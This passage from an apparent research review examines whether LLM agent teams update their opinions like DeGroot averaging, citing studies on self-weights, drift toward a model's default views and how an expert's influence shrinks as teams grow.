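With α = 0.75, an agent counts itself three times as much as any one neighbour, so its self-weight is 0.60 with two neighbours and 0.33 with six. Two equally confident neighbours can never outvote it, but if it has six, any five of them can.

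| α | GPT-4o, two neighbours | GPT-4o, six neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 74% |
| 0.25 | 73% | 77% |
| 0.50 | 75% | 82% |
| 0.75 | 79% | 85% |
| 1 | 78% | 80% |

The percentages are the group's final accuracy. An α of 0.75 also worked best most often for the other models and network shapes, so some resistance to other agents seems to help. But the small differences between neighbouring rows could be noise, since Han and colleagues state only that their standard errors were below 9 points.

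These results concern the program's rule more than the models' own behaviour. Even with a self-weight of α = 1, when the rule ignores neighbours, fully connected groups of GPT-4o became unanimous in only 2.9 rounds on average. The agents could still read each other's verdicts before giving their own, so they were probably influencing one another outside the rule.

Han and colleagues also arranged agents in a hierarchy, with a hub making the final decision. The hub agreed more often with agents running the same model as itself, even when the others were more accurate. With GPT-3.5 as the hub, agreement was 81% with the GPT-3.5 branch and 69% with the GPT-4o branch. The researchers think hubs are more receptive to reasoning that resembles their own. This is plausible, but copies of a model tend to give the same answers even when they don't influence each other. Such a bias would make little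 difference to an expert that differs from its teammates only in its information, as in most Moon teams.

### Weights that change during a discussion

Bause and colleagues found that the weights vary between questions. Within each question, their model keeps the same parameters for all five rounds. This doesn't contradict the DeGroot model, but it makes the model less useful for prediction, because we can't infer the weights for one question from those for another. They also found that starting confidence predicts influence, which restores some of the model's predictive value.

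If the weights change during a discussion, a model with a constant weight can match the final opinions and still be wrong about other rounds. Suppose an expert never moves, and a group of non-experts give it a weight of 0.4 in the first round, then 0.2, 0.1 and so on, halving each time as they become more set in their views. After four rounds, the expert's share of their opinions is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.59. A constant weight of 0.2 gives the same result. But it predicts a share of 0.20 after the first round, when the true share is 0.40, and 0.83 after eight rounds, when the true share is 0.61 and has almost stopped rising.

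If the weights change on a schedule that doesn't depend on anybody's opinion, the expert's influence is still well defined, as it is when agents speak in turn. But if the weights depend on what the agents think, for example because they stop listening to someone who disagrees too strongly, the expert's share of the final opinion also depends on what they think. A π_E measured in one discussion then doesn't apply to another with different starting opinions, even if the question and the agents are the same.

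Estimating the weights separately for early and late rounds, using many discussions of the same question, would directly test whether they stay fixed. Without that comparison, agents who become less open to others' opinions over time are easy to confuse with agents who have a constant pull towards their starting opinions, since both stop short of agreement. None of the studies in this section reports such a comparison. Their evidence for fixed weights is that a model with fixed weights fits reasonably well, which is weaker than evidence that the weights don't change between rounds.

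### The DeGroot–Friedkin model

The best-known model of changing weights, the DeGroot–Friedkin model, draws on the psychological idea of reflected appraisal, that people become more sure of themselves when they see they have influenced a group. In the model, a group discusses a series of issues, and on each one the members average their opinions with fixed weights until they agree. Each member's self-weight for the next issue then equals its influence on the last one (*Evolution of Social Power in Social Networks with Dynamic Topology*, 2017). The proportions in which a member divides its remaining weight among colleagues never change.

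Suppose that in a team of four, each non-expert gives the expert three times the weight it gives any other colleague, the expert weights its colleagues equally, and everyone starts with a self-weight of 0.25. The expert's influence then rises from 0.375 on the first question to 0.43 on the second and 0.46 on the third, and it approaches 0.50, because success makes the expert more confident and that confidence gives it more influence.

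In a team of N ≥ 3 members with any preference k for the expert, the expert's influence settles at k/(k + N − 1). This is the same influence the expert has when everyone, including the expert, counts the expert k times with fixed weights. In that fixed-weight case, every agent's self-weight already equals its influence, so reflected appraisal leaves the weights unchanged. Letting self-weights change therefore doesn't remove the effect of team size.

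The result is different in a more extreme network, the star, which Jia, Friedkin and Bullo (2017) consider in *Opinion Dynamics and Social Power Evolution*. Everyone listens only to a central member, who listens to everyone. With equal and fixed self-weights, the central member would have half the influence. When self-weights follow influence, the central member ends up with all the influence in any group of three or more. An expert can avoid dilution in this way only if the non-experts stop listening to each other, which agents reading a shared transcript are unlikely to do.

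The original model requires a series of issues, but a Moon team discusses only one exercise. Jia and colleagues also analyse a version in which self-weights change after every round of a single discussion. They prove that the self-weights approach the same limits as in the original model, except in special cases, such as when one member starts with all the power.

But in a single discussion the adjustment comes too late to help the expert. In the team of four, the expert's self-weight rises from 0.25 towards 0.50, but the equations give its starting opinion a weight of only 0.36 in the final opinion, slightly less than the 0.375 it would have had if the starting weights had stayed fixed. After the first round, the expert's starting opinion accounts for only 0.25 of its own current opinion, compared with 0.45 of each colleague's. When its self-weight then rises, the expert holds on to an opinion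 that came mostly from its colleagues.

Later work relaxes other parts of the model. *On the Analysis of the DeGroot-Friedkin Model with Dynamic Relative Interaction Matrices* (2017) allows changes in how each agent divides weight among its colleagues, and *Dynamical models for distributed social power perception in Friedkin-Johnsen influence networks* (2025) adds a pull towards starting opinions. But reflected appraisal has a basic limitation as an account of experts' influence, because an agent gains confidence from having been influential, whether or not it was right. The same process would therefore strengthen a persuasive non-expert.

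### How people weight an expert

In *The Effects of Member Expertise on Group Decision-Making and Performance*, Bonner, Baumann and Dalal (2002) found that human groups that knew who their most capable member was gave that member's views more weight than groups that did not. Naming the expert similarly helped LLM teams in the student election exercise, but had almost no benefit in the two survival exercises.

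People also tend to weight their own and a partner's opinions too equally when one of them is more accurate. In *Equality Bias Impairs Collective Decision-Making across Cultures*, Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015) asked pairs of people in Denmark, Iran and China to make difficult visual judgements. When the partners disagreed, one of them decided for both after seeing how confident each had been. The more accurate partner gave the other's opinion too much weight, while the less accurate partner gave the other's opinion too little. The bias persisted when participants received feedback on who was performing better and when they could earn money for accurate joint decisions.

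In DeGroot terms, the expert's e was too high and the non-expert's d too low, the combination that most reduces an expert's influence. Equal weights can greatly increase error when abilities differ as much as in the example of independent errors, where the variance was 4 for the expert and 100 for the non-expert. A pair that averages its two estimates equally has an expected squared error of 26, more than six times the expert's alone.

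The Moon teams also compromised after learning who knew best. But Mahmoodi and colleagues studied only pairs, so their experiment doesn't show whether people give an expert less weight as a group grows. It does show that people can be biased towards equal weights even with only one colleague, when there is no majority for an expert to resist.

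## Whether a single exchange works like averaging

The simplest test of the DeGroot model is to show one agent one message from a peer and see how the agent's opinion changes. If the agent averages, its new opinion lies between its old one and the peer's, and the weight it gives the peer doesn't depend on how far apart the two opinions were. Language models often deviate from this pattern, but much of the deviation comes from drift towards the model's own view, and peers may still influence it in roughly the way averaging predicts.

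### Measuring one exchange

In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) ran this test on eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The 45 claims were 15 facts, 15 common myths (such as that goldfish have a three-second memory) and 15 statements that nobody can yet settle. Each exchange started from a chat history in which the model seemed to have already stated its confidence, say 50%, that a claim was true. A message then reported another participant's estimate, say 80%, and asked the model for an updated figure.

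The starting figure and the peer's figure each took seven values from 5% to 95%, and the peer's message came in four wordings. In a control condition, the model had to reconsider without a message from a peer. This makes 9,135 exchanges per model and 73,080 in total.

Dhayalkar calculated a model's credence, a number from 0 to 1, by averaging all possible two-digit answers, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. The test did not use written answers because chance affects which number a model writes.

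The realised weight is the share of the distance to the peer that the agent covers:

λ = (x_i′ − x_i)/(x_j − x_i)

Here x_i is the agent's opinion before the message, x_i′ is its opinion afterwards and x_j is the peer's opinion. Suppose the agent starts at 0.50 and the peer says 0.80. If the agent moves to 0.62, the realised weight is 0.12/0.30 = 0.4, which is ordinary averaging. If it moves to 0.95, the weight is 1.5, because it has moved past the peer's opinion. If it moves to 0.44, the weight is −0.2, because it has moved away from the peer's opinion.

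In a DeGroot exchange between two agents, λ is simply the fixed weight W_ij, so it must lie between 0 and 1.

### How often the models left the range

The table gives the share of exchanges in which each model's new credence fell outside the convex hull, here the range between its own starting credence and the peer's. The stricter count includes only cases where the model left that range in the direction opposite to its drift when it had no peer. The last two columns show how far an exchange shifted the average of the two agents' opinions.

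| Model | Left the range | Stricter count | Moved away from the peer | Shift on true claims | Shift on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 68% | 38% | 22% | +0.23 | +0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% | 10% | 19% | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22% | 9% | 8% | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38% | 13% | 22% | +0.07 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34% | 8% | 13% | +0.10 | −0.02 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38% | 5% | 24% | +0.11 | −0.04 |
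| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 4% | 14% | +0.19 | −0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 9% | 5% | +0.05 | −0.08 |

The DeGroot model predicts zero in every column. (It doesn't always preserve the plain average of a team's opinions, but it does when two copies of a model give each other the same weight.)

The first column overstates the problem for averaging. In one seventh of the exchanges, the peer agreed exactly with the agent, so the range was a single point and almost any change fell outside it. The planted starting opinions also make drift likely. A model that seems to have said it is only 5% sure that water expands when it freezes will probably return to a high figure, whatever a peer says. In every model except the smallest, more than three fifths of the departures from the range were in the direction of the drift.

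The stricter count may be too low because it leaves out cases where the message pushed the model further in the direction it was already drifting. It is still at least 4% for every model, so drift doesn't explain all the departures.

Dhayalkar treats movement away from the peer as active repulsion, which no table of non-negative weights can reproduce. But drift can produce a negative realised weight without any repulsion. Suppose a model starts at 0.50 and would drift to 0.70 on its own. A peer says 0.20, and the model answers 0.60. Its realised weight is 0.10/(−0.30), or −0.33, although the peer's message lowered its answer from 0.70 to 0.60. An agent that first drifted to 0.70 and then gave the peer a weight of 0.2 would also answer 0.60. The figures for movement away from the peer don't correct for drift, so they don't measure how often models actually react against a peer.

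The drift differs a good deal between models. The two smallest Qwen models became more confident in facts and myths by about the same amount, so they were agreeing with the claims, not recalling evidence. Llama became more confident in facts and less confident in myths, so a departure from averaging can bring a group closer to the truth.

### The wording of the message

Dhayalkar presented the same number in four ways: in neutral wording, as coming from a participant who was "certain about this one", as coming from a participant who was only guessing, and in neutral wording padded with extra words. The wording changed the realised weight for most models, and the padded version showed that length alone didn't explain the effect.

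The way an agent states its view is less of a problem for the DeGroot model if it stays the same across rounds, because the agent's weight can then include its effect. No single weight fits an expert that hedges in the first round and insists in the third.

The wording of a claim also affects what a group concludes. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, Fukushima (2026) had groups of 32 copies of Llama 3.1 8B judge false claims about the climate, and the groups mostly came to accept them. When Fukushima rewrote four of the claims to say the opposite, the groups accepted those too, so the final share of correct agents rose from between 0% and 43% to at least 98%. Qwen3 8B did not consistently side with the claim, and single queries to a 70-billion-parameter Llama showed no clear bias toward agreeing with it.

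### Twelve agents, then ten thousand

For each model, Dhayalkar also ran 80 real groups of 12 agents for eight rounds, with each agent reading one neighbour's number per round. The gap between the highest and lowest opinion grew in 6% to 26% of rounds, depending on the model, although it can never grow under DeGroot averaging.

The groups were used to compare two predictions of each agent's next opinion. One came from DeGroot averaging with a weight of one half on the neighbour. The other came from a fitted rule, which interpolated from a table of the model's measured responses to pairs of starting figures. The DeGroot error was 1.28 to 4.05 times as large as the fitted rule's. The comparison favoured the fitted rule, which used 49 measurements for each claim, while the DeGroot weight was set at one half without fitting. Comparing the fitted rule with a DeGroot model that had a fitted weight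 and a constant drift would have been fairer.

More seriously, DeGroot averaging can get the direction of change wrong. On a false claim, groups of Qwen2.5 3B agents became less confident over the eight rounds, while DeGroot averaging predicted that their confidence would rise. Small errors in the same direction add up, so a rule that predicts single steps fairly well can still get the outcome wrong.

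Dhayalkar then used the fitted rule to simulate populations of 10,000 agents over 30 rounds. Network connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the final average. Four of the eight models usually ended up accepting the false claims, but the simulations included only two such claims, one about the Great Wall of China and one about the human brain.

In some simulated runs, a tenth of the agents permanently held a credence of 0.95 in the direction of the truth, like an expert that never gives way. They moved the population's final average by at most 0.15. DeGroot averaging would predict a shift of about 0.36 over the same 30 rounds if a well-mixed population started at 0.50 and gave each neighbour a weight of one half. The fixed agents mostly prevented agreement. With Qwen2.5 3B, the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 91% to 17%.

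These conditions differ from those in a Moon team. The models are small, each opinion is a single number, messages contain no arguments, and no model is the designated expert. The large populations are simulated with copies of a measured response table, so any error in the table recurs in every exchange.

### Evidence from other models

Stronger models also depart from linear updating. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city, then gave them advice supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy. Gemma 3 12B's response to opposing advice had a sharp threshold. When the adviser's stated accuracy was 60%, the model usually switched answers if its initial confidence was below 0.92 and usually kept its answer if it was above. The threshold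 was 0.77 even when the stated accuracy was 50%, equivalent to chance.

Opposing advice also changed Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as probability theory would justify, while supporting advice had about the right effect. GPT-4o overreacted to opposing advice too. An expert with this tendency would give in too easily when a non-expert objected.

Much newer models can respond differently to the same person depending on which way that person pushes. Wang (2026), in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, had nine models, including GPT-6 and Claude models, estimate account balances for an auditor. A human character then called the estimate too high or too low without offering evidence. No model yielded significantly when the client's finance chief wanted a lower figure. When models yielded, they usually moved towards a more cautious estimate, and mostly for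 the auditor's colleagues. The challenges named no figure, so no realised weight can be calculated, but a weight that depends only on the speaker could not produce this pattern.

The best counter-evidence comes from *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026), which predicted each agent's new stance from its starting stance, its previous stance and the average of its neighbours. For the Claude and GPT agents that changed their views, this linear formula explained at least 94% of the variation, and the starting stance hardly mattered. That is what DeGroot averaging predicts. Most of the predictive power came from the agent's own previous stance, though, so the high score is weak evidence about peer influence. (The next section covers fits to whole discussions.)

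Agents can also distort their beliefs when they put them into messages, before the listener updates. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.4 exaggerated beliefs in both directions, Llama 4 Scout shifted them all downwards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mainly amplified negative ones. Groups that averaged the distorted messages could become confident of the wrong answer. A pull towards starting opinions reduced the damage.

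### Separating peers from bias

In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) made the most direct attempt to separate a peer's influence from a model's own leanings. They gave each of two agents an opinion between −2 and 2 on one of twelve topics, such as vaccination or pizza, and had them exchange arguments for five rounds. After every round, the researchers asked each agent for its opinion, then removed the question from its memory.

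They modelled each change of opinion as the sum of four effects. The peer's effect was proportional to the distance between the two opinions, as in DeGroot averaging. The other three were a pull towards the LLM's default view of the topic, a tendency to agree with any statement, and a pull on the second speaker towards the first speaker's opening position.

The pull towards the default view explained most of the movement in the four open-weight models, and the peer's effect usually came second. In GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the peer's effect was about as large or larger. Since some of the Moon agents were GPT-4o-mini, this moderately supports the averaging explanation. But these two models changed their opinions least, and the peer's effect was relatively large partly because their biases were weak.

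All the effects faded within a few rounds, which suggests that a peer's weight falls during a conversation. Brockers and colleagues assumed in their model that the peer's effect is linear, so they did not test this. Most of their topics had no answer that an expert could know.

### The transcript as memory

In the DeGroot model, an agent carries its latest opinion from one round to the next. A language model agent's reply depends on the text in its prompt, so its earlier answer carries over only if the software includes it there.

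Liu (2026), in *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (a different Liu from the lead author of *Social Networks of LLM Agents*), tested this with groups of five GPT-4o agents that rated gender stereotypes. In some rounds, the prompt included the average of the other agents' answers and a blend of that average with the agent's own. Liu measured how far each agent's new answer diverged from its previous blended position. The divergence averaged 0.046 with the peer information and 0.116 without it, which was close to the level for agents that never communicated. The effect did not last, and divergence rose again whenever the information was removed. When every prompt included the information, divergence fell from 0.438 to 0.001 over ten rounds.

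Liu concludes that the agents' influence on one another is "stateless" and that this contradicts DeGroot averaging. Stateless influence is plausible, although the evidence comes from ten runs, and agents could have achieved a low divergence just by copying the blend in the prompt. The claim of a contradiction goes too far, because rounds without peer information also left out the agent's own earlier answer, so the software had in effect set the agent's self-weight to zero. The DeGroot model describes agents that keep their previous opinion, as Moon agents do through the transcript.

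An agent's self-weight depends partly on whether the software shows the agent its own earlier answer. In the study by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma changed its answer after opposing advice in 85% of cases when its first answer was hidden, but in 39% when it was visible. Fukushima found that adding one line stating an agent's current answer made the agent much more likely to keep it.

According to the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), 94.7% of debate systems keep a record of the current debate but not of earlier ones. Systems differ in how much of that record agents reread. In the standard form of debate that *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026) describes, agents see only the answers from the last round, so mistakes can carry forward but older positions drop out, whereas agents in a Moon team reread the whole record.

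An agent that rereads the whole transcript changes its position more slowly, even if it averages exactly. Suppose the expert always ranks the heating unit 12th and its only colleague starts by ranking it 4th. If the colleague averages the two latest opinions, it moves to 8, 10, 11 and 11.5 over four rounds. If it averages every position in the transcript, it moves to 8, 9, 9.5 and about 9.8, because its opening 4 is still included in the average. It would need about eighty rounds to reach 11.5.

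This makes a short discussion worse for the expert at every team size. The table shows the expert's share of the non-experts' opinions after four simultaneous rounds, assuming the expert never changes position and each agent gives equal weight to all the positions it uses.

| What each agent averages | Team of 2 | Team of 4 | Team of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest opinions only | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
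| Every position in the transcript | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

Real agents presumably don't give every line equal weight. Liu and colleagues model this by summing all the messages an agent has received from each source, giving less weight to older messages and more to better ones. If old messages lose weight quickly, the result approaches averaging the latest opinions.

Both rows of the table still describe linear updating, but a transcript also contains arguments, repetition and messages of different lengths. In group budget discussions among recent models, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) found that agents had more influence if they spoke later or wrote longer messages. DeGroot agents who take turns also gain influence from speaking late, but the basic model does not include message length.

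### Consequences for an expert

No experiment here measured how an expert's influence changes with team size under non-linear updating, so what follows is inference.

With a threshold like Gemma's, the weights depend on the opinions, so the expert has no single influence weight π_E. A small change in the expert's starting opinion might have no effect, while a small drop in a non-expert's confidence might make it switch completely.

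Drift would weaken even an expert that never gives way. Suppose each non-expert gives the expert a weight d and the model's own leaning a weight c, and averages the rest among the non-experts. Their opinions settle at a point where the expert's share is

d/(d + c)

With d = 1/N and c = 0.1, this share is 0.83 in a pair, 0.71 in a team of four and 0.56 in a team of eight. Without drift, it would eventually reach 1 at all three sizes, so drift can make a temporary effect of team size permanent. Drift would lower accuracy when the model's leaning is wrong, as it probably is on Moon items that only the expert's information corrects.

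Agents' responses can be nonlinear and still show the dilution that averaging predicts. In Fukushima's 31,824 single queries to Llama 3.1 8B, the chance that an agent sided with the correct answer followed an S-shaped curve, but each extra message weakened the effect of every message. One formula that fits the data makes a message's weight proportional to 1/(1 + 0.9k), where k is the number of messages. If each agent in a team of N receives N − 1 messages, a message in a team of eight has 26% of the weight it has in a pair, compared with 25% under equal averaging.

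The match may be a coincidence, because an exponential formula fits equally well and gives 43%. The messages also came from anonymous peers, and a named expert's message might not lose weight in the same way. Both formulas still support the basic idea behind expert dilution, that a message counts for less when an agent reads more of them, even in a model that does not update linearly.

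## Whether the model predicts where whole discussions end

The weights in a DeGroot team determine both how fast the members come to agree and which opinion they agree on. In experiments with language models, the weights have predicted the speed fairly well but often not the final opinion. This is a problem for the averaging explanation, because an expert's influence concerns only the final opinion.

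We can't infer where a team will end up from how fast it converges. Suppose the non-experts each give the expert a weight of d = 0.4, and the expert gives them e = 0.2 in total. The gap between the expert and the others shrinks to 1 − d − e = 0.4 of its size each round, and the expert ends up with two thirds of the influence. If we swap the two weights, the gap shrinks at the same rate, but the expert ends up with one third of the influence.

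### Twenty agents and eighty rounds

Yazici and colleagues tested both predictions. Groups of 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents discussed one of eight topics, such as Bitcoin, veganism or remote work, for 80 rounds. An opening prompt randomly assigned each agent a stance of strongly for, strongly against or neutral. Most groups talked over a random network, and later prompts stated each agent's weights, so the researchers knew the intended weight matrix in advance.

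The agents usually came to agree. On Bitcoin, the standard deviation of their opinions fell from about 0.4 to about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The DeGroot model predicts that disagreement halves every ln 2/(−ln μ) rounds, where μ is the size of the weight matrix's second-largest eigenvalue. If μ is 0.8, that takes about three rounds. The measured halving times closely matched this formula across about 110 discussions with different networks and self-weights.

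The final opinions did not match the model's predictions, with a root-mean-square error of 0.32 on the same scale. When Yazici and colleagues sorted the outcomes into for, neutral and against, the model was right 32% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. With only two categories, for and against, it was right 60% of the time.

These scores are a slightly harsh measure of the model. The starting opinions were an even random mix, so a weighted average of twenty of them is nearly always close to the middle. If the agents have roughly equal influence, the predictions have a standard deviation of about 0.1. The low scores therefore mainly show that groups did not end in the middle, and are weak evidence on whether different starting points led to different outcomes.

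A further 150 discussions, on Bitcoin and veganism, are more informative because each began with a large majority on one side. Groups that began mostly against Bitcoin stayed against it, but groups that began mostly in favour could turn against it. On veganism, the bias was in favour. Choosing different weights wouldn't fix the model, because a minority would need a great deal of influence when it opposed Bitcoin and very little when it supported it, and the stated weights were unrelated to who held which view.

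A small drift toward a shared default view would explain why DeGroot averaging correctly predicted how fast the agents converged but not the opinion they reached. Suppose every agent takes 5% of its new opinion from a default view that all copies of the model share, and forms the rest by DeGroot averaging. If μ is 0.8, disagreement halves in 2.5 rounds instead of 3.1, a difference that would be hard to notice in noisy data. But after t rounds, only 0.95^t of the group's opinion comes from the agents' starting opinions, which is 81% after four rounds, 36% after 20 and less than 2% after 80.

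Even a weak drift can therefore determine the outcome over eighty rounds. The Moon teams talked for only four rounds, so drift would have to be much stronger to matter as much there.

### Agreement without discussion

Agents can also come to agree without influencing one another. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026), groups of ten agents discussed subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. After each round, the agents answered six survey questions, and their answers placed each agent on a scale from −1 to 1. In control runs, agents answered the same survey repeatedly without seeing one another's statements.

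Among Claude Opus 5 agents, the standard deviation fell from 0.47 to 0.14 without discussion and to 0.16 with it, so consensus in these groups was little evidence that the agents had influenced each other. Among GPT-4.1 agents, it rose to 0.60 without discussion but fell to 0.34 with it.

Peers had a clearer effect when the agents had firmer personas. With those personas, every Claude Opus 5 agent stayed on its assigned side when left alone, but only 60% did after a discussion.

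Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also compared several mathematical models on the ordinary discussions. The Friedkin–Johnsen model fitted best for three of the six LLMs, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 5. A model of shared drift fitted best for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and a model that pushes agents towards the extremes fitted best for Claude Sonnet 5. For the sixth LLM, the leading models were too close to separate. DeGroot averaging was not clearly the best fit for any LLM, though the best model sometimes changed with the topic or group size.

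*Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (Nasim and Fay, 2026) also treats convergence and direction as separate phenomena. Its simulated populations consistently lost diversity even when no campaign tried to persuade them, but how far their average opinion drifted varied considerably from claim to claim.

### Why another study found a close fit

He and colleagues tested DeGroot averaging very differently from Yazici and colleagues, and their results seem to conflict. In He and colleagues' discussions about an invented person, Noah, some LLMs followed DeGroot averaging closely. The typical error in predicting an agent's next sentiment score was about 0.01 for DeepSeek V3 and 0.11 for Mistral Large.

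| | Yazici and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Group | 20 agents, 80 rounds | 5 agents, 20 rounds |
| Topic | Eight real subjects | An invented person |
| Instruction | Combine own and others' opinions in stated proportions | Combine others' messages with own previous opinions |
| Scoring of messages | A general language model (GPT-5 nano) | A sentiment classifier trained on tweets |
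| Weights | Set before the discussion | Fitted after the discussion |
| Prediction tested | The final opinion | Each agent's next opinion |

The instructions are too similar to explain much of the disagreement. The scoring methods probably differ in accuracy, but random scoring errors would not consistently turn groups against Bitcoin. The topic matters more. He and colleagues chose an invented person so that the LLMs would know nothing about the subject beforehand, which should remove much of the drift. Their discussions were also shorter, so any remaining drift had less time to build up.

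The most important difference is that He and colleagues fitted the weights to the discussions they were trying to explain. A fit of this kind can mistake drift for influence. Suppose two agents start at 0 and 1, ignore each other, and move halfway to a default view of 0.8 in every round. Their opinions are then:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 |
| Round 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Round 2 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
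| Round 3 | 0.7 | 0.825 |
| Limit | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A DeGroot model in which A gives B a weight of 0.4 and B gives A a weight of 0.1 reproduces every number in this table. It assigns 80% of the influence to B, although neither agent influenced the other.

A second discussion with the starting opinions swapped would expose the mistake. The fitted weights would predict a final opinion of 0.2, but the agents would end at 0.8 again. He et al. report no such test, so their close fits don't rule out drift towards a point within the range of the starting opinions. The same problem affects the Friedkin–Johnsen parameters that Bause et al. fitted separately for each question.

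However, the weights that Liu and colleagues imposed in advance predicted their groups' final numerical estimates fairly well.

### Starting the group somewhere else

*When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* separates averaging from drift toward the language model's default view by having groups discuss the same claim several times, each time with a different average starting opinion between 0 and 100. If a group simply averages with equal influence, its final average should rise by one point for every point added to the starting average, a slope of 1, whereas the slope should be near 0 if the default view decides the outcome.

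On four debatable subjects, including remote work and nuclear power, the mean opinion in groups of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro shifted by no more than about 1.5 points on average. On the claim that the Earth is flat, the Claude and GPT groups moved about 46 points towards rejecting it, while the Gemini groups hardly moved.

The models also differed when asked how much of the Earth's surface is water. Qwen3.7 Max groups ended near the correct 71% whether they started at 15% or 90%. Gemini and DeepSeek groups stayed near their starting values.

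A group can therefore average on one question and follow its model's default view on another. A Moon ranking is probably somewhere in between, because it has a correct answer that the models get only partly right. The default view also depends on training. When Brockers and colleagues fine-tuned an LLM on strongly opinionated statements, some of them misinformation, the opinion its discussions settled on shifted accordingly.

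These newer LLMs followed DeGroot averaging surprisingly closely on debatable subjects, given the strong topic biases that Yazici and colleagues found. One possible reason is that the agents in Yazici's study wrote prose, whereas the agents in this test exchanged numbers. Prose can change how much LLMs respond to their peers. DeepSeek moved further towards a single peer's number than any of the other four LLMs measured, including Qwen. But when groups of six argued in free text for four rounds, only the Claude and GPT groups converged, while the DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen groups stayed split.

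It is therefore risky to predict a whole discussion from a weight measured in a single numerical exchange. A separate measurement of how far an agent moved towards a group arguing in prose worked better. Across sixteen LLMs, it correlated at −0.70 with the disagreement left at the end. But it predicts only whether a group will agree, and an expert's influence depends on what the group agrees on.

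### Adding a default view to the model

The obvious repair is to put the default view into the equation. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, did this for groups of 30 agents discussing climate change, vaccines or gun control. If b is the default view that all the agents share and c is its weight, their model is, in the notation used here,

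x_i(t+1) = g x_i(0) + c b + (1 − g − c)[W_i1 x_1(t) + … + W_in x_n(t)]

Setting c to zero gives the Friedkin–Johnsen model with the same pull g for everyone. Probine and colleagues fitted the parameters to 24 discussions for each combination of LLM and topic, then predicted eight other discussions from their starting opinions. The LLMs were small versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3.

Adding the default view reduced the accumulated error in the group's average opinion by 14% to 88%, depending on the LLM and topic. Adding a pull towards starting opinions barely improved the predictions, and its weight never exceeded 0.04. A model with no peer influence often predicted about as well as the full one, although the fitted weights on peers were above zero in every case. Drift also explains why Dhayalkar found that averaging could predict single steps reasonably well but still be wrong about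 where a group of twelve would end up.

The fitted weights imply that an expert would have limited influence on where a discussion ends. Gemma 3 agents discussing gun control gave their peers about 16% of the weight and the default view about 17%. If one agent in such a group never changed its opinion, and the others divided their peer weight equally, its opinion would eventually account for 49% of the others' opinions in a pair, 24% in a team of four and 12% in a team of eight. For Llama 3.1 on the same topic, the figure would be about 1% even in a pair. These numbers are rough because they are extrapolated from larger groups with no expert.

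The estimates also depend on how Probine and colleagues measured opinions. They scored an agent's first opinion from its prompt and later ones from its posts. If the scoring method treats prompts and posts differently, the difference could look like drift. In a small check against human ratings, the scores were also noisier for messages that doubted human-caused climate change. Probine and colleagues acknowledge that the default view in their model may partly reflect the scoring and the prompts.

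*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* models each agent as having its own default view, called a hidden anchor, and estimates that view from the discussion. Three copies of an LLM diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms over five rounds. In each round, each agent read one other agent's answer. Every answer gave probabilities for five diseases. Each LLM worked on ten cases, with three discussions of each case.

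The table shows how much of the variation in the agents' opinion changes each model explained, first in the discussions used for fitting and then in new discussions of the same case. A negative number means that always guessing the average change would have been more accurate than using the model.

| LLM | DeGroot, fitted | Hidden anchor, fitted | DeGroot, new | Hidden anchor, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
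| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.13 | −0.94 |

The hidden anchor looks like a huge improvement for all three LLMs in the discussions used for fitting, but in new discussions it clearly helps only for Llama. The Friedkin–Johnsen model does no better than DeGroot averaging on new discussions.

Llama's agents also left the convex hull of the starting probabilities most often. In 77% of Llama's discussions, at least one agent's probability for the correct disease rose more than 10 percentage points above the highest starting value, compared with about a quarter of discussions for the other two LLMs. But Llama's groups settled on the correct disease less often, in 43% of discussions compared with 57% for each of the others.

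DeGroot averaging explains little for any of these LLMs, but this task is a weak test of it. Three copies of one LLM that read the same symptoms will often start with similar opinions, and averaging predicts no change when agents already agree. A team with an expert starts with a real disagreement, so averaging might explain more there.

### What anchoring does to an expert

In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, team members are anchored to their starting opinions. This anchoring can dilute the influence of an expert who never changes their opinion, no matter how long the team talks.

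A single stubborn agent eventually wins over a DeGroot team, but two who disagree make consensus impossible. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* explains that if the stubborn agents influence all the others, their opinions then fully determine the outcome. Anchoring works in much the same way, because a non-expert pulled towards its starting opinion is in effect listening to a stubborn agent who holds that opinion, and the expert always has to compete with it.

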